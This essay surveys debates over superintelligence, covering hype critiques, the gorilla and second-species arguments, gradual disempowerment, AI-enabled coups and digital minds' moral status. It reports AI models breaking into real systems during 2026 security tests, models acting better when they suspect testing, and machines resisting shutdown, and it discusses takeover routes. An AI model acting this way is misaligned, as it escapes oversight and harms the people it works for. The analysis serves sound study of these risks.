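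Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect less dramatic change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. The last stage is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. The two expect AI to take decades too, and they expect more and more people to be employed in telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

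They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. They focus instead on power, the ability to change the world, which people have always increased through technology. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, greater intelligence would give a machine little advantage at some of the tasks that matter most in a takeover. They expect people to stay in charge through ordinary means such as audits, access controls and fail-safes, and they think governments should make society resilient instead of trying to stop the technology from spreading.

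The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch's finding that top-scoring models failed to meet its standard for employees on any task fits the claim that success on tests doesn't quickly lead to useful work. But Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is limited because a dynamo, unlike AI, couldn't help redesign the factory. They and the *AI 2027* group wrote a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* later in 2025, in which they agreed that AI would be a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when, or whether, it will arrive.

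### Shared visions of the future

Descriptions of the future can have effects even if they are wrong. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions support and people perform in public. Their early work was about countries such as South Korea, which built part of its idea of national development around nuclear power.

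Such a vision includes an idea of how people ought to live as well as what technology will do. It attracts money, staff and political support, which make the promised technology more likely. Once people are used to the vision, they may forget that anyone chose it. A warning of extinction isn't a shared vision in this sense, because nobody wants it to come true, but the world without superintelligence that campaigners prefer could become one.

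Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies the idea to *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*. One is about 1,000 words long and the other about 10,000, and their styles differ, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

1. In the self-exemption move, the writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it. Amodei dislikes leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict doubled lifespans and cures for most mental illness.
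2. In teleological naturalization, the writer presents the decisions of a few companies as the next step in history. Altman writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination were already there.
3. In qualified acknowledgment, the writer admits a risk and immediately outweighs it. Altman writes, "It will not be an entirely positive story, but the upside is so tremendous".
4. In implicit indispensability, the writer makes the company necessary to the future without presenting it as a business. Amodei mentions "collaborations with Anthropic" on a project about democracy, but no competitors, revenue or investors.

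The quotations fit the labels, but Barkett sometimes makes the essays sound more confident than they are. Amodei uses the phrase "eternal 1991" for a lasting advantage of democracies over dictatorships, and Barkett treats it as a forecast of permanent triumph. Amodei calls that outcome "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" and writes that he sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy. Barkett credits Altman with a single concession to risk, but heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports that the same essay warns of wars over scarce AI and of AI becoming a tool for the rich. Barkett also counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, but there are at least four.

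Barkett concludes more broadly that the companies' position produces these moves. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have reasons to sound different, so their similarity suggests something stronger than personal taste. This is possible, but two texts from the same autumn are little evidence for it, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the pattern. Zuckerberg's essay would be a useful third case. It lacks the fourth move, because he praises Meta's resources by name and criticises its rivals. Barkett limits the claim to companies that stress safety, which would exclude Meta but leave only the two companies the theory was based on.

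The third move, qualified acknowledgment, is also hard for any optimist to avoid, because ignoring the risks is naive and anyone who mentions them but stays optimistic has made the move. Barkett judges the concession by whether it changes the rest of the argument. Amodei does better on that test than Barkett allows, since his doubts about politics make his political predictions much more tentative than his medical ones.

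Barkett did not study readers, so describes the essays only as attempts to create a shared vision. These attempts don't seem to have gone well in the United States. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, fasterplease cites a Pew survey in which 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts, and suggests that Altman wrote *The Gentle Singularity* partly to calm people down. Barkett also points out that both essays say AI will help people in poor countries, but that these people had no part in deciding what kind of help they want.

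### Whether it is all hype

Some critics think these visions are mainly salesmanship. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this criticism further by describing "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise in the meantime, whereas ordinary hype promises something soon, so people find out fairly quickly whether it was true.

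If a company promises a new kind of insulin and the insulin doesn't work, the failure is obvious. The promise of AGI is vague enough that a company can respond to setbacks by changing the product, the date or the definition. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors and technology leaders use this uncertainty to keep money coming in, make one future look unavoidable and present democratic regulation as an obstacle.

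In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Sam Altman suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might let AI either work out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on Earth. He wrote that nobody would want to choose between the two, "so let's go build". He also promised news about financing and called more computing power the key to more revenue.

*Three Observations*, from February 2025, is more revealing because it contains an argument. Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. By itself this should worry an investor, because if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, three steps take a thousand times. He also observes that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially.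 He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim about value, for which he gives less evidence than for the other two.

The first reply to the charge is that the technology has improved a great deal. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI lacked "technical feasibility", and capabilities then grew faster in 2026 than most forecasters had expected. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for instance, rose about sixfold in nine months. Some of the promises could also be checked. *The Gentle Singularity* predicted that systems able to produce new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. It also predicted that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027.

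The second reply is that many of the people giving warnings have no AI to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole industry to stop. They do sell a book, but so do the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor, whose earlier book is *AI Snake Oil*. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Someone who gives up a job at a leading AI company to say this is unlikely to be promoting its products.

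These replies work better against the claim that superintelligence is a fantasy than against the claim that the companies' visions serve their interests, because a forecast can be sincere, accurate and good for business at once. A warning can also be good for business, since it implies that the product is extremely powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of existential risk lets investors present a gamble as a moral duty. That argument fits what OpenAI said in 2023, that superintelligence was too hard to stop and "so we have to get it right", but it doesn't fit Coxon or people who want nobody to build superintelligence.

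Rapid progress also doesn't show that any particular future is unavoidable. The 2023 post called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on". In November 2026 two of its three authors wrote that every leading AI company should be willing to commit to never building it if the alternative was losing control. They may not keep that commitment, and their competitors may not make it, but proposing it implies that people could decide against building superintelligence.

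## Whether a more intelligent machine would take control

People who expect humans to lose control of a superintelligence usually argue from a comparison between species, as Bostrom did with gorillas. Humans decide what happens to other animals largely because humans are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans might decide what happens to humans. The comparison is easy to grasp, but it leaves out how a machine would gain that power and why it would use it.

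### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem, and a Cato Institute review quotes his definition. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where humans let them. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that if gorillas could discuss their situation, their opinion would be "very negative indeed".

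A group can have autonomy without supremacy. Canada is not the strongest power in North America, but Canadians make their own laws. Humans might similarly stop being the most powerful beings on Earth and still run their own affairs, if the machines left them alone or something restrained the machines. Gorillas have lost both supremacy and autonomy, which makes it easy to assume that losing one means losing the other.

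The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cuts the argument down to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and one conclusion, that this is scary. He likes it as a prompt for intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic". The missing steps are in a longer version by Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, which he calls the "second species" argument:

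1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will by default conflict with what people want.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, claims only that there is a significant chance of all this happening if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. He is most confident that people will build such AIs, and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals. Ngo gives no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that the four steps have chances of 95%, 60%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the steps before it. The chance of all four is then about 32% (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8), so someone could think each step is more likely than not and still expect people to stay in control.

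A one-in-three chance would still be alarming. Ngo borrows Russell's example of a message from space announcing that aliens will land within a century. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they would be foolish not to prepare.

### Where human power came from

The argument doesn't need intelligence to be a single scale, only that machines outperform people at the kinds of thinking that bring power. AI Impacts lists the objection that a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone. But being better than machines at some kinds of thinking wouldn't give people much protection either. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that hasn't stopped people from dominating them.

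A more serious objection is that humans didn't get their power from individual brains. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the decisive steps were symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn physics as people today, but had nobody to teach them. Vinding calls these steps from nothing to something, and thinks machines can't repeat them because people have already taken them, though a machine could still improve on human physics.

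Vinding also rejects the idea that people would understand a superintelligence no better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. People can think abstractly, so they already know that any machine will need energy and that its signals can't travel faster than light. This is a good objection to treating superintelligence as magic, but it doesn't show that people could control it, just as meteorologists understand hurricanes quite well but can't stop them.

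Ngo accepts that intelligence doesn't bring power by itself. Modern people know far more than anyone did in the Stone Age, but he very much doubts that one of them could take over that world with only this knowledge. The visitor would have no metal, no allies and no shared language. Vinding makes a similar point about technology, noting that if everyone woke up with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding also uses an example from Ramez Naam. Intel has long used computers to design better chips for the next computers, but its growth slowed anyway.

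A superintelligence would start in a better position than the visitor to the Stone Age. It would have read much of what people have written and would arrive in a world full of factories, bank accounts and networked computers. Ngo also expects AIs to copy themselves and learn from one another. If culture and cooperation made humans powerful, a million copies that share everything they learn could become powerful in the same way. The cultural explanation is therefore a strong argument against a takeover by one brilliant program in a laboratory, but a much weaker argument against a takeover by machines that already work throughout the economy.

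Vinding also cites chess, but that evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Elo ratings predict how well one chess player will do against another. A beginner might be rated 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3,600. The range among humans is therefore far wider than the gap between the best human and perfect play, the reverse of what people expect when they picture Einstein just above the village idiot and machines far above both. But the standard formula gives the human champion an expected score against the perfect player of 1/(1 + 10^(718/400)), or about 0.016. That is fewer than two points in a hundred games, so a lead that looks small on the Elo scale can still decide nearly every game.

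### Whether machines would want control

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks some humans want to rule others because natural selection shaped our species that way, and he sees no reason to expect the same of a machine that people designed. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he compares the worry to fearing that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize cattle because they fly better than eagles. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that comes with it.

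In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies that a machine doesn't need an instinct to seek power. Almost any objective is harder to achieve once the machine is switched off, so a capable machine would avoid that whatever its objective was. Money, computers and influence are also useful for most purposes. On this view, a machine could pursue them without any emotion, just as a traveller who wants to reach Rome first looks for a ticket.

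Pinker and opponents such as Bostrom and Russell agree that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. Pinker concludes that a brilliant machine needn't want power, while Bostrom and Russell conclude that it needn't want what is good for people. These conclusions are compatible. The two sides disagree about whether machines with very different goals would end up taking the same intermediate steps.

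How much a machine gains by preventing its own shutdown depends partly on its goal. A program that translates a letter and then stops gains almost nothing by preventing a later shutdown, while one told to maximise a company's profits for twenty years gains a lot. Even then, the machine might protect itself well enough by being too useful to replace, without taking control. Russell's reply shows that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show that most goals would lead to a takeover.

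People could perhaps avoid the problem by never building machines with long-term goals. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that people will hold back, because assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better when they can act on their own, and buyers pay for that. He also doesn't believe that people would refuse to give machines much power. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed the leadership.

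In 2026, several companies reported that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models appeared to be pursuing their assigned tasks recklessly, with no sign of a wish to rule anyone. This is closer to what Russell describes than to the urge to rule that Pinker and LeCun reject. Newer models overstepped their limits less often in some tests, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so their good behaviour was weaker evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

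Ngo worries that his argument about goals may rely too much on treating machines like people. He thinks this is hard to avoid, because humans are the main evidence that intelligence matters so much, and humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence. Without that drive, high intelligence might have changed very little. This gives some support to Pinker and LeCun, since the best example of a species gaining control had the motive they say machines lack.

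### Machines that people design, train and sell

Gorillas had no say in what humans would want, but people choose how to train an AI, can test it thousands of times before releasing it, and can decline to release it. Customers also have little use for a disobedient product, and Russell counts this commercial pressure as a reason for optimism. In training by human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. This made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots and helped make it a success.

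This is the biggest weakness of the species comparison, but it doesn't make the comparison useless. Human feedback rewards answers that people like, and a model can learn to give those answers without adopting the goals its developers intended. Ngo expects an AI's goals to conflict with people's by default, because human wishes are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Customers also want conflicting things, and an advertiser may be very happy with an AI that manipulates everyone else.

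Pinker expects the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to deal with any serious danger. Russell answers that the same culture produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He adds that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail, so it can't be a reason for them to stop. That seems right, though most dangerous technologies have become safer after early accidents. The disagreement is about whether people could learn from accidents with AI, or whether the first serious one would leave them no chance to.

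Most AI systems, Russell says, pursue a fixed objective. His solution is to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. If this works, resistance to shutdown results from a particular design and not from intelligence itself. But the machine would have to stay uncertain in the right way, and its developer would have to choose this design over one that gets more done.

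Many people assume that they could switch off any machine that misbehaved. Russell thinks a superintelligence would have foreseen this and prevented it, and compares relying on the off switch to trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. But a machine in a single data centre might foresee being switched off and still have no way to keep the electricity on. Nielsen's argument is harder to dismiss. He asks whether anyone could switch off Facebook, even if most people agreed that it was harmful. Once businesses and governments depend on a system, powerful people will want it to keep running.

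### Other pictures of unequal minds

Anyone who picks the gorilla comparison has already half decided how the story ends. Other unequal relations turn out differently, because each makes its own assumptions about the stronger side:

| Picture | What happens to the weaker side | What the picture assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and humans | They survive where the stronger side allows it | The stronger side wants the same land and has goals of its own |
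| Sparrows and an owl | The owl probably eats them | The stronger side has dangerous appetites before anyone trains it |
| Ageing parents and a grown child | The child looks after them and makes more and more of the decisions | Upbringing and a shared nature produce lasting affection |
| Pets and their owner | They are safe and well fed, but the owner decides whether they breed | The stronger side enjoys their company |
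| Bees and humans | People protect them | The weaker side provides something that is hard to replace |
| Jellyfish and humans | Each mostly keeps away from the other | Avoiding a conflict is cheaper than winning it |
| Plankton and humans | People ignore them | The stronger side's projects don't get in their way |

In a fable from Bostrom's 2014 book, a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant before it has worked out how to tame one. The sparrows could train the owl, but its nature exists before the training starts. An AI developer has at least some influence from the beginning over what the AI comes to want.

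*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses bees, jellyfish and plankton to argue that catastrophe is unlikely even if a machine's goals conflict with people's. It argues that species mostly end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help them find rodents. The essay argues that greater ability doesn't change the odds, because it makes cooperating and avoiding conflict easier, just as it makes killing easier.

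Counting species is a poor way to estimate those odds. Most sea creatures are safe from people because they have nothing people want. The essay concedes that human indifference has harmed rainforest species. A superintelligence that needed land and electricity would want things people use every day. Cooperation might not last either. The essay imagines a machine that collects rare orchids and hires people to find them, but it could build robots to do this instead, and a more advanced machine could build better ones. Horses worked closely with people for thousands of years until engines replaced most of them.

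Unlike the animals in these examples, people can already talk with machines, so they could at least bargain. The essay cites the AI researcher Katja Grace on why humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful jobs in small spaces, but nobody can explain the work to them or agree on a price with them.

None of these relations leaves the weaker side in charge. Bees flourish with no say over farming, and a well-loved cat can't refuse a trip to the vet. Even a baby, which gets adults to do almost everything for it, depends on their wanting to. The kinder comparisons therefore suggest that people might be treated well, but don't show that they would keep control.

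### Three ways to lose control

People use "losing control" for at least three outcomes. One is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize power against people's wishes. In one version Ngo describes, a single AI makes technological breakthroughs that nobody else can match. In the other, several AIs gain influence until together they are more powerful than humans and the AIs that side with humans. Just as a human coup needs soldiers and officials who go along with it, an AI would need human helpers or machines that could do their jobs. A takeover should therefore become easier as people automate more of the army, the civil service and the power grid.

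This leads to a second way of losing control, in which nobody seizes anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence through many separate and sensible decisions to let machines do things better. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy.
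2. They also do so because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.
3. If machines do the work, businesses will no longer need workers, and governments will no longer need their taxes.
4. Companies and countries that keep people in charge will lose to competitors that don't.
5. Economic power also buys political and cultural influence, so losses in one area make it harder to resist in the others.

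A government's need for human soldiers can do a lot to protect its citizens. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, or that the crowd includes their relatives. Obedient machines would remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues also point to states that get most of their revenue from oil, which tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't need to tax them.

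Some researchers distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but no longer shape what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. The first could be quite pleasant and look like success on most economic measures. These researchers think that making each AI obey its owner wouldn't prevent either outcome, because owners would be under pressure to hand decisions over to AI.

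Pinker's and LeCun's objection has little force here, because this scenario doesn't require a machine to want power. It is still open to doubt, because people often delegate without losing control. A parliament, for example, can let a central bank set interest rates and later change the law if it dislikes the results. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether handing over decisions would leave people unable to take them back. It might, if nobody still knew how to do the work or if those who wanted to reverse course had no bargaining power left.

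Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts describe a society sliding into disaster without much resistance. He notes that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people forming movements, changing their minds and passing laws, often before a technology arrives. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, since he expects the fear of advanced AI to cause serious conflict of its own. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition to overcome it.

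Jedlička is right that the slide wouldn't be smooth, but resistance can still fail. Its chances probably depend on when it comes. A strike works when an employer needs the strikers, so workers have the most power before machines can replace them, which is also when the danger seems least urgent. Laws and habits may last after workers lose that power. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. The early stages might also be hard to recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with machines that work alone, so a worker who lost a job to such a team would see a human rival with better tools.

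The third possibility is that a few people stay in control and everyone else loses it. Some humans could still correct or stop the machines, so this isn't a loss of control to machines, but for most people the difference might not matter much. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants. Advanced AI could replace many of them, so a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might seize power with very little help, even in an established democracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds slower routes to power, such as using a temporary lead in technology to file vast numbers of patents or influence the rules in one's own favour.

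In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who used AI to seize power would also make it easy for the AI to take that power. The plotters would have to trust the system with weapons and decisions, and couldn't easily have other people monitor it. If the coup succeeded because it didn't need other people's agreement, few people would be able to undo it.

### When the machine obeys

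Nielsen thinks the debate about whether machines will escape control has distracted people from a more basic danger. Superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever used it, and that power could be disastrous even if every machine did exactly as its user asked. His argument builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could destroy civilisation. Nobody knows of one so far, but a superintelligence that sped up science might find one centuries before people would.

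Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s and hoped to bring about the end of the world. It had scientists and money but lacked the skill to do that. Nielsen fears that obedient superintelligence would supply the skill. A well-designed AI could refuse such requests, but armies and some open-source developers would want versions with fewer restrictions, and people can also remove the restrictions. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly available model much more helpful for dangerous work.

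Nielsen concludes from this that work on making AI obedient also makes it easier to sell, as training on human feedback did for ChatGPT, and so brings more money and talent into building more powerful systems. He believes many people who do this work at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a catastrophe more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. Many AI safety researchers dislike this conclusion.

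Nielsen thinks the best objection to his argument is that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. Laws, police and safety standards improved along with technology, and defenders would have superintelligence too. He replies that institutions may be too slow this time and that defence can be much harder than attack, as it is with nuclear weapons. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows what such a technology would be or how fast it would arrive. But Nielsen's argument does show that obedience isn't enough for safety. He goes too far when he says that whether machines escape control isn't fundamental, because good laws and better defences would be of little use against a superintelligence that no one could stop.

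Nielsen's argument also makes it harder to decide who should have superintelligence. Altman's plan to make it cheap and widely available would protect people from a small ruling group, but would also put it within reach of groups like Aum Shinrikyo. Keeping it in a few hands would reduce that danger but make a coup easier. Nielsen wants more people to work on government and defence outside the AI companies, so that the companies don't gain more power, but he says he doesn't know what to do beyond that.

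## What would become of human status

People could keep a superintelligence fully under control and still feel that they had lost something, because they would no longer be the most capable beings they knew of. People who worry about "human status" may mean rank (being the most capable beings known), moral status (having interests that others are obliged to respect), or felt worth (their own belief that they matter and are needed).

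Rank, moral status and felt worth can each change without the others. If a hospital buys a robot that performs surgery better than its best surgeon, she loses her rank but keeps her moral status, so the hospital still can't take one of her kidneys without her consent. She might feel useless, or she might be glad to spend more time talking to patients. She could also lose her felt worth without a robot, if she retired while still the best surgeon in the country and had nothing to do. Moral status is harder to lose, because ignoring it doesn't remove it. Slaveholders ignored the moral status of people who were just as capable as they were.

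A superintelligence would by definition surpass humans at nearly everything. People wouldn't necessarily lose their moral status or their sense of worth as a result.

### Whether moral status rests on intelligence

The argument that a superior machine would outrank people morally starts from how people treat animals:

1. Humans count for more than other animals because they are more intelligent.
2. If more intelligence brings higher moral status below the human level, it also does so above that level.
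3. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than humans.
4. So it would count for more than humans, perhaps by as much as humans count for more than pigs.

Many people accept something like the first step, even though they would hate the conclusion, but they don't apply it to one another. A Nobel laureate has no stronger claim to a hospital bed than someone who struggled at school. A newborn can do less than a grown pig on almost any test, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never talk or make plans. Hardly anyone concludes that these humans count for no more than pigs. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, and Peter Singer uses it mainly to argue that animals deserve better treatment.

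One way to repair the first step is to count potential, since babies will become intelligent later, but that doesn't cover someone whose disability is permanent. Another is to count membership of a species whose members can typically reason. This covers every human but does little to block the conclusion, because superintelligent machines would belong to a kind that typically reasons much better.

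Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the search for an ability that qualifies someone for moral status. She argues that people owe one another respect partly because everyone is some mother's child, which strangers can recognise as well as relatives can. On this view, moral status does not depend on intelligence, so a machine would not gain it by being clever. But her account might also exclude a machine that could suffer, which seems too hasty.

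In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham offered a different basis for moral status, writing that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Babies, pigs and people with severe disabilities can all suffer. On this view, a superintelligence that felt nothing would have no moral status. If it did have feelings, they might be much richer or more intense than human ones, and whether humans ranked below it would then depend on feeling instead of intelligence.

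### Whether a greater mind could count for more

Most people who believe in human equality hold some version of the threshold view. On this view, any being with certain capacities is a person, and all persons count equally, however far above the threshold they are. John Rawls compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. The rival view is that moral status rises with a being's capacities.

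Philosophers argued about this well before many people expected superintelligence soon, when they asked whether people with drastically enhanced minds would outrank everyone else. In 2009 Allen Buchanan defended the threshold view, which holds that everyone with the capacities that make someone a person has the same status, however strong those capacities are. He argued that persons have their status because they can give reasons, respond to them and be held to account. Someone who does this better is still doing the same thing, and so is not a higher kind of being. He also found no convincing candidate for a capacity that could make one person count for more than another.

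Buchanan's view protects people less than it seems to. He distinguished moral status from particular rights, which can depend on competence. Children have full moral status, but they can't sign contracts or vote. If most people were enhanced, they might raise the standard of competence for important decisions until ordinary adults fell below it. A superintelligence could reason the same way and treat people like much-loved children, with equal moral status but no say in important decisions.

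Jeff McMahan, also writing in 2009, raised the opposite problem. Anyone who ranks humans above animals because of their mental capacities has to explain why beings with far greater capacities wouldn't rank above humans. Defenders of the threshold view reply that there is a last threshold and humans are past it. This may be true, but it is convenient for humans to believe, and another species capable of the same reasoning might have placed the last threshold just below itself.

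Nicholas Agar took this further in 2013. He argued that stones have no moral status, mice have some and persons have more, so there may well be a level above persons. Nobody can describe the capacity that would bring it, but a mouse can't understand what sets persons apart either. This induction is weak because it extends a series of three, and people would also be unable to describe a higher capacity if there weren't one. Agar concluded that if such beings could exist, it would be wrong to create them, because they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, much as people now use animals in medical research. The less certain people are about the threshold view, the more weight they should give this warning.

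A rescue case shows where the views differ. A firefighter in a burning building can save a woman or a computer running a mind far greater than hers, but not both. The computer's mind has experiences and no backup copy.

| View | Whom the firefighter should save |
|---|---|
| All persons count equally | Neither has the stronger claim, so perhaps toss a coin |
| Status rises with capacities | The machine |
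| All persons count equally, but compare what each would lose | Probably the machine, if it would have had a longer or richer life |
| People may favour their own kind | The woman |

The third row reaches the same answer as the second for a different reason. Many people would save a child before a man of ninety because they think the child has more to lose, without thinking that the old man is a lesser being. So someone could save the machine without believing that it has higher moral status. Small changes to the case matter too. If the machine had a recent backup, it would lose only an afternoon, while the woman would lose her life. If the machine ran a hospital, saving it might save hundreds of people, which is a reason to save it even if it has no feelings.

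The degrees view has its most alarming results outside emergencies. Suppose a machine's interests count a hundred times as much as a human's. A person's broken leg would then matter more than a minor annoyance to the machine only if it were more than a hundred times as bad. People reason in roughly this way when they treat the nuisance of mice in their kitchens as more important than harm to the mice.

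### Minds that can be copied

Equal status might not protect people either. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", a 2021 chapter by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, distinguishes two ways a digital mind could have a stronger claim than a human. A "super-patient" would have higher moral status, as in Agar's argument. A "super-beneficiary" would have ordinary moral status but get far more well-being from the same resources. It might run much faster than a brain and fit many years of experience into one, cost very little to keep, or feel pleasures beyond any human's.

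Digital minds can also copy themselves. If one mind and all its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than a billion after thirty days (2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion). With one vote each, they could outvote the people of any country except perhaps India and China, so humans could lose every election even though everyone counted equally. One vote per person has worked in democracies partly because nobody can create large numbers of new voters so quickly.

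Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They don't conclude that humans should hand everything over. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, the third option is almost as good as the second. It could also be nearly as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds might make the world so rich that 0.01% of it would be more than people own today.

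The compromise is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to settle the argument about moral status first. But it depends on enormous growth, and on somebody enforcing the human share after humans have become a tiny minority. All of these arguments share the problem of enforcement. Moral status determines what others owe you, but a superintelligence could agree that it owes people a great deal and still fail to provide it.

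### What researchers and the public believe about AI experience

Much of this matters only if machines can have experiences. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, report a survey from May 2024 of 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences and 825 American adults, chosen to be nationally representative. They told respondents that a system has subjective experience if it perceives things, or feels pleasure or pain, from a viewpoint of its own. They asked some respondents for the chance that an AI system would have it by certain dates, and everyone for the chance that no AI system ever would. The median answers were:

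| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The team also asked how confident people would need to be before giving such a system at least some moral consideration. The median was 65% for researchers and 67% for the public. A researcher who gave the median answer to both questions would start to take an AI system's interests into account before 2100, while a member of the public who did the same would still be slightly short of the required confidence by then. There may be no one in either group who gave both median answers, though.

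Even when they were confident that an AI system had experiences, respondents were more willing to give it duties than rights. Strong majorities wanted it to behave honestly and answer for its actions, while support was lowest for autonomy and for civil and political rights such as voting. Respondents supported protecting the welfare of such systems much less than that of animals or the environment, and about as much as that of businesses. Both groups were divided on whether to protect the systems for their own sake.

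Dreksler and colleagues didn't ask whether a superior machine could count for more than a person. People who ranked a machine with feelings about level with a business would probably say no, but their answers may change if they encounter machines that seem to feel. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. There was no such task for which most researchers thought this. So if a machine did these jobs well, many ordinary people might take that as a sign that it had subjective experience, while many researchers would not.

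### Religious accounts of dignity

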